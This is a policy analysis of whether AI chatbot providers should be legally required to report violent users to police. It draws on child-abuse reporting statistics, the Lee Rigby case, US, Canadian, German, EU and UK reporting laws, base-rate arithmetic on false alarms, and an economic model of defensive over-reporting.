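NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as containing enough information for the police to act on, and 4.5 million as informational, which means that the company sent too little information or that the file was viral and already known. These add up to 23.3 million, more than NCMEC received, possibly because it counts a report once for each country that gets it. With either total, NCMEC considers at least four in five reports usable. However, it is judging whether a report has the necessary details, and a detailed report may still describe nothing illegal.

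A small share of reports already concern organised violence. In 2025, more than 3,000 involved what NCMEC calls sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push vulnerable children to harm themselves or others. Canada listed one such network, 764, as a terrorist entity in December 2025. A platform that reports a 764 member for abuse material may therefore be reporting a suspected terrorist without having to judge whether the person is a terrorist.

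### Reports from AI providers

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, the first year it counted them, and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025 it first announced 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training models. Amazon's reports contained nothing that could lead to an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now gives "more than 400,000" for 2025, about six times the 2024 total. This figure apparently excludes Amazon's reports.

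In more than 145,000 of the 2025 reports, users had put an abuse file into an AI tool without any written instructions. In over 30,000 more, they had uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate new material. About 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made material. About 3,000, less than 1 percent, fell into the remaining category, which includes exploitation through chat. Another 200,000 did not make clear how anyone had used AI. When companies did specify the use, their reports were overwhelmingly about files. With so few reports about chat, the system offers little practice in judging conversations.

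OpenAI filed 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, 69 percent more than the 75,027 it filed in the first half of 2025. It filed 947 in the first half of 2024. These counts are a poor measure of how many offenders there were. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or image, and that it sends follow-up reports on the worst cases. Its reports averaged more than three files each in 2024 and about one in 2025 and 2026.

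OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026) recommends that providers combine reports by user or incident instead of sending one for each file. Judging by its own figures, OpenAI was probably not yet doing this consistently. The paper also recommends that providers have a person review what software flags before reporting it, say whether material looks AI-generated, and, when the suspicion rests on messages, include enough of the conversation to make its meaning clear. These are sensible rules for reports of violence too. OpenAI files about 300 CyberTipline reports for every referral it makes over violence, so it has had far more practice reporting child sexual abuse material.

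### What limits the system

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is based on dozens of interviews with people at platforms, at NCMEC and in police forces. The researchers considered the CyberTipline worthwhile. It leads to the rescue of children and the prosecution of offenders, according to *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study. But estimates of the share of US reports that end in an arrest ranged from about 5 to 8 percent.

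The researchers thought that choosing which reports to pursue was a harder problem than the volume officers complained about. Two reports may look identical, each describing a single uploaded image, when only one would lead to a man who is abusing a child. Many platforms sent too little information for anyone to tell the difference. Some did not mark reported images as viral when users were sharing them as a joke or in outrage. NCMEC had trouble improving its software, partly because technology companies could pay engineers more. American search law also caused delays, because officers often need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has viewed.

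Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, found several improvements only three months later. The REPORT Act had become law in the meantime. Its longer storage period matters because an officer with a backlog could easily take more than 90 days to reach a report, and the evidence might be gone by then. The Act also made it easier for NCMEC to store its data with outside companies.

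The quality of reports has improved less. In 2025, more than one in ten company reports still did not allow NCMEC to tell where the offence had happened. NCMEC named 12 companies whose reports mostly had this problem, including several AI firms: Amazon AI Services, xAI, the image generator Invoke AI, and Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI chatbots. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026. Public criticism may have helped, but the law gives companies little reason to do better. Techdirt's *Our Online Child Abuse Reporting System Is Overwhelmed* blames misaligned incentives, and the statute supports this explanation because it penalises companies for failing to report but lets them decide what a report contains.

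### What European police found

Police in Europe can say how many of the reports they receive describe a crime. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 52 percent of them (106,353) were relevant under German criminal law, according to its *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The BKA's president, Holger Münch, told reporters that it passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can combine many reports, so the lower number does not mean that the police abandoned the rest. Münch also said that 75 percent of leads end with an identified suspect, and that he would expect 95 percent if internet companies had to store IP addresses for three months.

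Denmark received 10,918 reports in the same year and opened 2,097 cases. Sweden received 23,834 and told the Commission that some did not describe crimes under Swedish law. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with reports they had set aside, some dating from 2018. Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that of about 4,200 reports they received in 2020, roughly a fifth contained actual abuse material and about 11 percent were false alarms, such as pictures of children playing on a beach.

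A report that fails the German test is not necessarily a mistake by the platform, because American and German law define illegal material differently and a moderator may not be able to tell a 17-year-old from an adult. Still, about half of the reports on the clearest category of illegal content went no further at one of Europe's best-equipped police forces, even after both the companies and NCMEC had processed them.

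The European Commission concluded that the available data were too poor to settle whether voluntary scanning was proportionate, but also that nothing suggested it was disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission cannot connect the scanning to convictions. He is right that the evidence doesn't show this connection, but the Commission reports that police identified thousands of children in the period it covered, and a count of convictions would miss a child whom police found and protected without a trial.

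### An illegal image and an ambiguous conversation

This system has faults, but it also has an advantage that a duty to report violent users would lack, because an abuse image is itself the offence. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) explains that making, possessing or sharing one is a crime in Germany. Most countries have similar laws. A reviewer can usually tell whether a file is illegal by looking at it, without considering what the user intended. Mark's case was unusual because the answer depended on something outside the picture.

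Whether a conversation about violence is connected to a crime nearly always depends on facts outside the conversation, which is why Diab says that a duty to report would make companies predict crimes. The exception is a message that is itself a criminal threat, as Florida prosecutors say of the one sent to Claude. Software has no list of confirmed dangerous conversations to match against, and such a list would be useless because each user writes something new.

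Among the offences that companies already report, grooming is the most similar to terrorist use of a chatbot, because the evidence is text that software has to interpret. A violence classifier would probably do no better than Yubo's 13 percent error rate, because a groomer writes to a child, who replies, and the messages are part of the crime, while someone planning an attack with a chatbot may have written to no other person and may not have committed any crime yet.

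Police can also check a report about an image by looking at the image. If they visit someone because of a conversation and find no weapon or plan, they cannot tell whether the provider was wrong, the person hid the evidence well, or the visit changed the person's mind. Error rates for reports of violence would therefore be much harder to measure than the ones Google and Yubo publish. An armed group's propaganda video is an intermediate case, because a company can match copies of it as it matches abuse images, but possessing one is legal in many countries.

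## How online platforms report terrorism and threats to life

Online platforms send the authorities millions of reports a year about child sexual abuse but very few about terrorism. British parliamentarians encountered this difference while investigating whether the intelligence agencies could have prevented the murder of a soldier in 2013. Legislators in several countries have since tried to close this gap, with little success.

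### The murder of Lee Rigby

On 22 May 2013, Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale ran down Lee Rigby, an off-duty soldier, near his barracks in London and killed him with knives and a cleaver. Two weeks later, a third party gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, an online conversation from December 2012 that none of the country's intelligence agencies had seen. In it, Adebowale told an extremist overseas that he wanted to murder a soldier because of British military action in Iraq and Afghanistan. He had no definite plan, but the extremist, whom investigators called Foxtrot and linked to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, encouraged him and suggested methods ranging from a suicide attack to using a knife.

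The fullest account is the *Report on the intelligence relating to the murder of Fusilier Lee Rigby* (2014) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, a parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence agencies. The report did not name the company that hosted Adebowale's conversation with Foxtrot, but BBC News' *Woolwich murder* reported that it was understood to be Facebook. Adebowale had eleven accounts there. The company's software had disabled seven of them, at least four over suspected links to terrorism, but nobody at the company read the accounts or told the authorities. Adebowale himself had closed the account that held the conversation. The software apparently did not examine what people wrote, so it missed the message in which he talked of killing a soldier.

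The committee concluded that the agencies could not have prevented the murder with what they knew, but that seeing this conversation might have changed the outcome. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, said the conversation would have justified a top-priority investigation, though he warned against guessing what would have happened next.

The committee recommended two very different triggers for reporting. In one passage, it said companies should review any account they closed over terrorism and report it if they found evidence of a specific intention to attack. In another, it said they should pass on every automatic alert that indicated terrorism to the authorities, who would take the next step. Reviewing closed accounts would produce few reports, each backed by a person's judgement, while passing on every alert could produce an enormous number.

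In Adebowale's case, the review might have found nothing. GCHQ eventually obtained the contents of six accounts and, apart from the conversation with Foxtrot, saw "nothing to point to intent". That conversation was in an account the company had not closed. Passing on the alerts could still have helped indirectly, because MI5 opened an investigation of Adebowale in January 2013 and the committee thought that news of the closures might have led it to look harder at his online activity. So the best-documented case for compulsory reporting supports the trigger that would also send the police the most reports about harmless people.

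Civil liberties groups thought the committee was blaming the wrong people. Jim Killock argued in the Open Rights Group's *ISC report into Lee Rigby’s murder is misleading* that the agencies should concentrate on targeted surveillance of people they already knew about, like Adebolajo. George Howarth, a member of the committee, said its findings made no case for new powers, according to HuffPost UK's *Government Accused Of Spinning Lee Rigby Murder Report*. The committee's evidence partly supports these criticisms. GCHQ had failed to report an earlier contact between Adebowale and another al-Qaeda extremist, and MI5 had not requested phone records that would have led to a third extremist. But even if the agencies had made better use of their files, they might not have obtained the conversation, which only the company held.

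The company agreed to get better at spotting imminent threats and reporting them to the police, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament Report* (2015), and the government settled for that promise. OpenAI made much the same promise to the Canadian government eleven years later. The UK Parliament eventually legislated in the Online Safety Act 2023, which included a duty to report child sexual abuse material but no equivalent for terrorism.

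AI providers are better placed to notice such a conversation than Facebook was. The seven companies that the committee questioned mostly acted only when someone complained, and two extremists who agree with each other have no reason to complain. An AI provider's own system takes part in every conversation, and the provider already scans what users write.

### The failed US bill of 2015

The Rigby case largely prompted an American attempt to require reporting by law, according to The Day's *Lawmakers want Internet sites to flag 'terrorist activity' to law enforcement*. In 2015 the Senate Intelligence Committee added a section to its annual bill that copied the rule on child abuse images. The section would have required online companies that obtained "actual knowledge of any terrorist activity" to give the facts to an agency chosen by the attorney general, but would not have required them to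 monitor anyone.

For that reason, the bill would probably not have helped in the case that inspired it. Facebook did not know about the conversation with Foxtrot. At most, the bill could have required it to report closing the other accounts, and only if a company is considered to know about decisions made by its software.

Supporters thought the burden was small. A committee aide said officials knew of posts companies had taken down that might have been useful to see. Michael Leiter, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center, called the proposal a high-tech version of "See something, say something."

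Opponents' main objection was that "terrorist activity" was undefined. A lawyer for the Internet Association, a trade group, wrote on the website of the law firm Steptoe that the criminal code defines abuse images but not "terrorist activity", which could include lawful speech. The lawyer argued that companies would report too much because they would be unsure what qualified. They would also have a reason to avoid learning about such activity, because a court might decide that a whole company knew about it if one junior employee had received an email. The lawyer also feared that authoritarian governments would copy the rule.

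Human Rights Watch (2015) and 30 other rights groups and trade associations added in a letter that, under the bill, the government could receive private messages it would normally need a warrant to read. The bill set no limits on how agencies could use the reports and gave users no chance to contest them. The groups also pointed out that American law already allowed companies to volunteer such information in an emergency.

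Senator Ron Wyden blocked a quick vote on the bill. In *Statement of Senator Ron Wyden Regarding the Intelligence Authorization Bill* (2015), he cited the FBI director's testimony that companies were "pretty good about telling us" about serious cases, and said he had heard no agency suggest that the rule would help catch terrorists. The aide had told The Day that law enforcement would find the information useful. Neither Wyden nor the aide gave figures.

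Senators dropped the section that September, according to The Washington Times (2015). Two of them revived it as a separate bill in December, days after the San Bernardino attack, and a House version died in committee the following year. The revived bill expressly covered the distribution of information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. That wording fit people who post bomb manuals but would apply poorly to a chatbot, because the user only asks for the instructions and the company does any distributing.

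### Canada's 2021 proposal

In July 2021 the Canadian government proposed that platforms deal with harmful content, including terrorist content and incitement to violence, within 24 hours of a complaint. Officials realised that fast removal could hide dangerous people from the police before anyone had investigated them, so they wanted a reporting duty to make up for this.

The Government of Canada's *Technical paper* set out two options for when a platform would have to report. Under the first, it would have to notify the RCMP when it had reasonable grounds to suspect an imminent risk of serious harm to a person or to property. Under the second, it would have to notify the police of offences on a list that the cabinet would draw up later, and notify the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency, of terrorist content and incitement. Platforms that reported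 in good faith would have been immune from lawsuits and prosecution. They would also have had to check that their reports did not unfairly affect particular groups. The proposal excluded services used only for private communication.

The Government of Canada received 422 individual submissions and nearly 8,800 more from organised campaigns. According to its *What We Heard*, most respondents criticised compulsory reporting. They objected less to the imminent-risk trigger, although many wanted clearer definitions of "reasonable grounds to suspect" and "serious harm". They thought the list of offences would require platforms to judge what was criminal. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called the reporting requirements "dangerous and chilling" in *Comments on the Federal Government’s Proposed Approach to Address Harmful Content Online* (2021).

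The Government of Canada's *Session Seven*, a worksheet for an expert advisory group, then concluded that the risks of a broad reporting duty were "likely to outweigh the benefits", partly because the government no longer planned to require removal within 24 hours. It still suggested a narrow duty to report the worst material, such as terrorist content, when a platform had removed it and suspected a risk of harm. The government adopted neither duty.

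The officials' original worry applies equally to AI providers that close an account without a referral. Bill C-34, which requires only disclosure, is more cautious than either of the 2021 versions. According to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told reporters after the shooting that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from OpenAI's own policy. She wanted the police to hear about serious concerns even when the threat was not imminent, but said reporting every suspicion was "just not workable".

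### Germany's reporting law and the Cologne ruling

Germany went further and passed a law. After a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle in 2019, legislators amended the Network Enforcement Act, which already required large social networks to remove illegal posts. From 1 February 2022, networks with more than two million users had to send the BKA posts they had removed after user complaints, along with information about the user who posted them, if there were concrete signs of a listed offence. This applied even if nobody's life was in danger. The offences included murder threats, incitement to terrorist attacks and extremist propaganda, according to JURIST's *Germany administrative court holds new online hate speech regulation violates EU law* (2022).

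Google, TikTok and Meta sued, followed by Twitter, according to the German technology site Basic Thinking (2022). On 1 March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne ruled in urgent proceedings that Google and Meta did not have to comply with the reporting duty for the time being. The court based its ruling on an EU principle that an online company answers mainly to the law of the member state where it is established, which for both companies is Ireland. The German internet industry association, eco (2022), welcomed the ruling as confirmation that law enforcement is the state's job. But the court ruled on which state may regulate a company, so a reporting duty in EU-wide law would have avoided the problem.

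The BKA had opened a central reporting office on the day the duty began, and the office stayed open. According to the German government, it received 36,015 reports between January 2024 and June 2025. Nearly all of those in 2025 came from "trusted flaggers", organisations such as anti-hate hotlines whose notices platforms must handle first. They sent 6,073 of the 6,241 reports in the second quarter, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025). Hotlines can report hateful posts because the posts are public, but they cannot see what someone types to a chatbot, so the police would depend on the provider to report AI conversations.

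### Two EU duties and the few reports they produce

The EU has two reporting duties that apply in every member state. One is in Article 14(5) of the regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022. A hosting service that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the police or prosecutors in the member states concerned. If it cannot tell which states those are, it must inform the contact point in its home state and send the information to Europol.

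The other duty, in the Digital Services Act, has a much lower threshold. Under Article 18, a hosting service must report any information that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The threat need not be imminent or related to terrorism. The report goes to the member state where the crime, the suspect or the victim is. If the service cannot identify that state, it must tell the authorities where it is established, Europol, or both. Fines under the Act can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Neither law requires a company to look for threats.

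Large platforms reported 61 cases to the BKA in one year under the Digital Services Act, according to heise online's *BKA*. NCMEC sent it more than 3,000 times as many reports of child sexual abuse in 2024. The BKA complained that the platforms were doing too little. It does find a great deal that they do not report, since it sent hosting services about 29,800 deletion requests in 2025, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*. But much of that material may be propaganda that threatens nobody in particular, which Article 18 does not cover. Platforms may also send some reports about Germans to Ireland or Europol rather than to the BKA.

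The German figure also suggests that a vague reporting duty backed by large fines need not overwhelm the police. Article 18 is vague because "suspicion" and "safety" could cover many angry posts, but German police have not been overwhelmed with reports. The most likely reason is that an unreported suspicion is hard to detect, since a regulator can rarely prove that a moderator who deleted a post also suspected a crime.

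### Whether the EU duty already covers chatbots

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that duties to report AI incidents mostly use channels created under older regulatory regimes. The same may be true of duties to report dangerous users. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service, European law already requires its provider to report such users, at a lower threshold than the one OpenAI uses.

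The Digital Services Act defines hosting as storing information provided by a user at their request. ChatGPT keeps past conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them, much like cloud storage, which the Act's preamble lists as an example of hosting. A hosting service need not publish anything, so it does not matter that the conversations are private. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also allows for AI systems to be intermediary services, the wider category that includes hosting, though its example is a chatbot that searches the web.

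The opposite reading is that people use a chatbot to get answers, not to store text, and that the saved history is a by-product, half of which the company produces. The EU's court has also made hosts' protection from liability depend on their playing a neutral, passive role, and that hardly describes a company whose model writes the replies. Legislators agreed on the Digital Services Act months before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't have intended it to settle the question.

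The storage reading is more convincing for an ordinary account with a saved history. Article 18 concerns information that raises a suspicion, and in a chatbot conversation that is mainly what the user typed, so it matters less who wrote the replies. The argument is weaker for a conversation that the provider deletes at once, and weakest for a business customer with zero data retention. Classifying ChatGPT's web search as a search engine would not settle whether Article 18 applies, since the article covers only hosting.

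Article 14(5) of the terrorist content regulation is much less likely to apply. The regulation covers hosts only to the extent that they make users' material available to the public, and private chats are not public. A chat that a user shares through an open link could be an exception.

If Article 18 does apply, a suspicion that a violent crime was likely would have been enough in Europe to require OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge conversations promptly. Some of its employees thought they saw a risk to other people's lives, and the company's finding that there was no imminent planning would not have mattered. Executives could still have argued that the company as a whole did not share its employees' suspicion, and the Act does not explain whose suspicion counts. It is also unclear whether a provider "becomes aware" of something when only its software has flagged it. European regulators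 could address all these points in guidance without new legislation.

### Britain's duty on individuals

British law already requires individuals, including a company's employees, to report certain information about terrorism. Section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000, which Parliament added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, covers information that a person knows or believes might materially help to prevent an act of terrorism, or to catch or convict someone involved in one. Anyone who fails to give the police such information as soon as reasonably practicable, without a reasonable excuse, commits a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have used the offence mainly against people close to attackers, such as the wife of one of the men who tried to bomb London's transport network in July 2005.

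The wording does not limit the offence to family and friends. Several AI companies have offices in London, and an employee there who read a conversation like Adebowale's and took it seriously would probably have to tell the police, whatever the company's policy. The duty depends on what the person actually knows or believes. An employee who honestly concluded that the user was fantasising would not be guilty, nor would anyone at a company whose software closed accounts without anyone reading the conversations. The offence probably could not be applied to a reviewer in California who has never been to Britain.

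Section 38B, like any duty confined to terrorism, would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge conversations. But the British definition of terrorism includes attacks in other countries, so a reviewer in London could have to report what a user reveals about a foreign insurgency.

Section 38B could matter most when employees and executives disagree, as they did at OpenAI. The section does not make clear whether an employee who tells a manager and then accepts the company's decision not to act has a reasonable excuse. A cautious lawyer would advise the employee to call the police anyway.

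## Why reporting duties produce too many reports

A reviewer who calls the police just in case protects herself from punishment and loses almost nothing by it. If reviewers at every AI provider did the same, the police would receive a great many reports about harmless people. Even reviewers who did not fear punishment would mostly report people who were not planning an attack, because attackers are so rare among a chatbot's users.

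### The arithmetic of rare attackers

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning an attack. Suppose also that the company's software catches 90 percent of these plotters and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else. No provider has published real figures, so these rates are assumptions, and generous ones. The software would flag 108 plotters and about 120,000 innocent people.

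Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they keep 90 percent of the true flags and clear 99 percent of the false ones, the company reports about 97 plotters and 1,200 innocent people, so roughly one report in 13 is about a real plotter.

Now suppose the law punishes a provider for missing an attacker, and the reviewers become more cautious. They keep 99 percent of the true flags but clear only 90 percent of the false ones. The company now reports about 107 plotters and 12,000 innocent people, which is about ten more plotters and 10,800 more innocent people than before.

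If the police could check every report, some people would accept that trade, since one attack can kill many. But suppose the police can check only 1,300 reports a week, the number the careful reviewers would send. If they receive 12,100 and can't tell which are serious, they will check about one in nine and reach 11 or 12 plotters instead of 97.

| What changes | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are right |
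|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (careful reviewers) | 97 | 1,200 | 7.5% |
| Reviewers fear a penalty | 107 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Software catches 99% of plotters, not 90% | 107 | 1,200 | 8.2% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.001% of others, not 0.01% | 97 | 120 | 45% |
| Plotters are ten times as common | 972 | 1,200 | 45% |

False alarms affect the odds that a reported person is a plotter far more than missed plotters do. Before any checks, the odds that a person is a plotter are 1 to 10 million. By Bayes' rule, each check multiplies those odds by how many times more often it flags a plotter than an innocent person. The software flags 90 percent of plotters and 0.01 percent of others, so it multiplies the odds by 9,000. Careful reviewers pass on 90 percent of the plotters they see and 1 percent of the innocent people, which multiplies the odds by 90. Frightened reviewers pass on 99 percent and 10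 percent, which multiplies them by only 9.9. If careful reviewers never dismissed a plotter, their multiplier would rise only to 100, but clearing more innocent people could raise it without limit.

A provider can't change how common plotters are, but legislators could extend the duty to cover supporters of armed groups as well. Providers would then have more people to find, but they would also make more mistakes, because a supporter's request to translate a speech looks much like a journalist's.

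The example is not a forecast. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, so its software must flag far fewer people than the example assumes, or its reviewers must dismiss far more. To get from 120,000 false flags to 15 reports, they would have to dismiss 99.99 percent. They face no statutory penalty for failing to report. If reviewers who feared a penalty reported 12,000 different innocent people every week, as in the example, they would report about 312,000 in six months, two and a half times the number of CyberTipline reports that OpenAI filed in the first half of 2026.

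A provider can tolerate many more mistakes when its response is milder than calling the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT respond to warning signs of violence in a user's recent chats by being more careful with information that someone could misuse. A novelist whom the software misjudges would get a vaguer answer about rifles, which is annoying but much better than a visit from armed officers.

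### How well software and experts judge violent intent

The worked example assumes that reviewers clear 99 percent of false flags, but there is little research on whether anyone could. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, a June 2025 paper, reports only a few earlier studies of software for detecting such texts, and the ones it describes deal with threats in Urdu.

Threats are hard to classify because their meaning depends on context. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) notes that people use the word "threat" to warn of a danger, to quote someone else or to condemn what was said. The sentence "Tomorrow, they will answer for it" can be menacing although it contains no violent words. Some attackers also mislead readers on purpose. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 filled his manifesto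 with irony and internet jokes that he expected outsiders to take literally.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to label 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The labels covered 28 categories, including violent thoughts. The researchers also labelled a sample of 560 messages by hand. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model and the researchers scored 0.566, and the researchers scored 0.613 with one another. The model was therefore nearly as consistent as the researchers, who often disagreed about categories they had written themselves. These scores cover all 28 categories, so agreement about violence alone may be better or worse.

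Labelling a message is also easier than predicting what its writer will do. One participant in the study came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. Almost any reviewer would have reported those messages as a threat to the employees. The participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A referral might have saved the participant's life, but not the life of any employee.

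Experts who know much more about a person than a chatbot company does also make many mistakes. In 2012 the forensic psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of the structured risk assessment tools used by clinicians and prison staff, covering nearly 25,000 people. Of the people the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41 percent went on to commit a violent offence. The assessors usually had criminal or medical records, and about a quarter of the people studied reoffended in some way. A chatbot company has no such records and is looking for something millions of times rarer.

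Some researchers hope to do better by measuring psychology instead of looking for threats. In *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, Wright, Lane and Shults (2026) argue that systems trained to recognise hate speech and violent manifestos rely too heavily on past data. They evaluate a method that uses people's language to estimate how strongly they feel at one with a group. All three are affiliated with the company CulturePulse, so their favourable assessment of the method needs independent confirmation. A high score would still not be evidence of a planned attack, because many soldiers and football fans feel at one with a group.

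Newer models will probably understand long conversations better than the ones in these studies, and may already do so. But even a model that understood every joke would lack information from outside the conversation, such as whether the user owned a gun. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) argues that researchers often overlook how little language models can tell about a person's offline circumstances.

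### What happens when police get too many leads

The clearest evidence that investigators can receive too many terrorism leads comes from the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency sent the FBI leads from a secret surveillance programme called Stellar Wind. According to a government review declassified in 2015, the FBI examined a sample of the leads from 2001 to 2004 and found that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. It later checked the leads that the programme's wiretaps produced between August 2004 and January 2006 and found that none had been useful. Investigating these leads took time that agents could have spent on other cases.

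Reports can also pile up before any investigator sees them. In 2009, Italy began to let banks use more of their own judgement about what to report, and its financial intelligence unit soon had a large backlog, according to *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022). The unit needed a new processing system to reduce the backlog.

Police can mishandle even an excellent lead. In January 2018 a woman who knew Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line and described his guns, his wish to kill people and her fear that he would attack a school. The FBI never passed the call to its Miami office, and about six weeks later he killed 17 people at his former high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted that its staff had not followed its procedures. Nobody has shown that the volume of calls was to blame, but extra calls about harmless people are unlikely to have helped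 staff notice this one.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006, final version 2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained why fear of punishment can make money laundering reports less useful.

In the model, a bank handles a payment that is either laundering or legitimate. If the bank pays to monitor the payment, it gets a suspicious or reassuring signal, which is right more often than not but never certain. The bank then decides whether to report the payment, and reporting also costs something. The government sees only whether the bank has filed a report, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. If the government proves that an unreported payment was laundering, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

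When the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor payments and has nothing to report. A moderate fine makes it monitor them and report only the suspicious ones, which is the best outcome. When the fine is too high, the bank also reports payments that look legitimate.

The bank will report a reassuring payment if the expected fine for not reporting it is higher than the cost of a report. The expected fine is the chance that the payment is laundering after all, times the chance that the government will find out, times the fine. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 reassuring payments is laundering, that the government would discover one in ten of those, and that a report costs $50 in staff time. The bank will then report every payment once the fine exceeds $5 million.

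If the bank reports everything, the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. The expected number of prosecutions falls back to its level without reports. Society is worse off than with no fine, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that helped nobody.

Takáts concluded from this that fines for failing to report should be lower for more harmful crimes. Governments investigate serious crimes harder, so a bank that stays silent about one is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it careful. Legislators usually do the opposite and raise penalties after an attack, as the US Congress did in 2001.

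Takáts's American evidence fits the model. FinCEN's fines for neglected reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of defensive reporting, in which banks filed mainly to avoid punishment. But prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, for instance because the FBI moved agents to counterterrorism after 2001. He called the evidence scattered and offered his remedies as suggestions for debate.

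Two Italian studies seem to disagree about whether he was right. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors had inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they had not. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly when the supervisors had followed up with a reprimand or a stronger measure. High-risk reports and weak ones both increased. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections, but they used a sound method and unusually detailed data.

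Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied 2009 to 2012 and concluded that Italian bankers were probably crying wolf. They estimated that banks had wrongly reported more innocent customers, and inferred from their theoretical model that banks had missed fewer launderers. Both studies can be right, because a bank under pressure may send more good reports and more bad ones, like the frightened reviewers in the worked example. The Italian inspections may also have been mild enough that, in Takáts's model, more pressure would still help.

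### How well the model fits AI providers

Much of the model also applies to AI providers. They are at least as uncertain about their users as banks are about their customers, and they also have to pay for monitoring before they have anything to report.

AI providers already face lawsuits for failing to report users. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that plaintiffs had filed 30 new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting by early September. A wrong referral harms a provider less than a missed one, though probably more than it would harm a bank, because the public rarely hears about a bank's reports but can read about Anthropic's calls to the police in the newspapers. Customers who dislike these calls can leave, which gives providers some reason for restraint.

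AI providers differ from banks most in how likely a missed report is to be discovered. Successful laundering stays hidden, but an attack is public, and the police usually search the attacker's phone and accounts afterwards. In the worked example, about 1 in 11,000 of the alerts that careful reviewers dismiss concerns a real plotter. If all of those plotters went on to attack, and the police always traced the conversations, a provider whose reports cost $50 each would have reason to report every dismissed alert once the penalty for missing a plotter exceeded about $550,000. A jury could easily award more than that for a single death.

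Suspicions that lead to nothing usually stay hidden, which is probably why the EU's Digital Services Act has produced so few reports. Providers are therefore likely to over-report possible attackers and under-report almost everyone else, including recruiters and fundraisers for armed groups.

The problem should be milder for chatbots, for two reasons. Takáts assumed that a bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government can't tell strong suspicions from weak ones. An AI provider can send whole conversations, which would let officers put the worst cases first, though someone would still have to read 12,000 of them. He also assumed that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank saw. Providers often keep conversations, as OpenAI did after it closed the Tumbler Ridge account, so a court can read what the reviewers read and decide whether their decision was reasonable.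 Judges would have to guard against hindsight, because a violent fantasy looks different after its author has killed someone.

### Providers that choose not to look

In Takáts's model, a bank that doesn't monitor its customers can still be fined when the government uncovers laundering, so a moderate fine gives it a reason to monitor them. The American rule on child abuse images, however, applies only to companies with actual knowledge of the images. If legislators set the same condition for reporting violence, a provider could avoid the duty by not monitoring its users.

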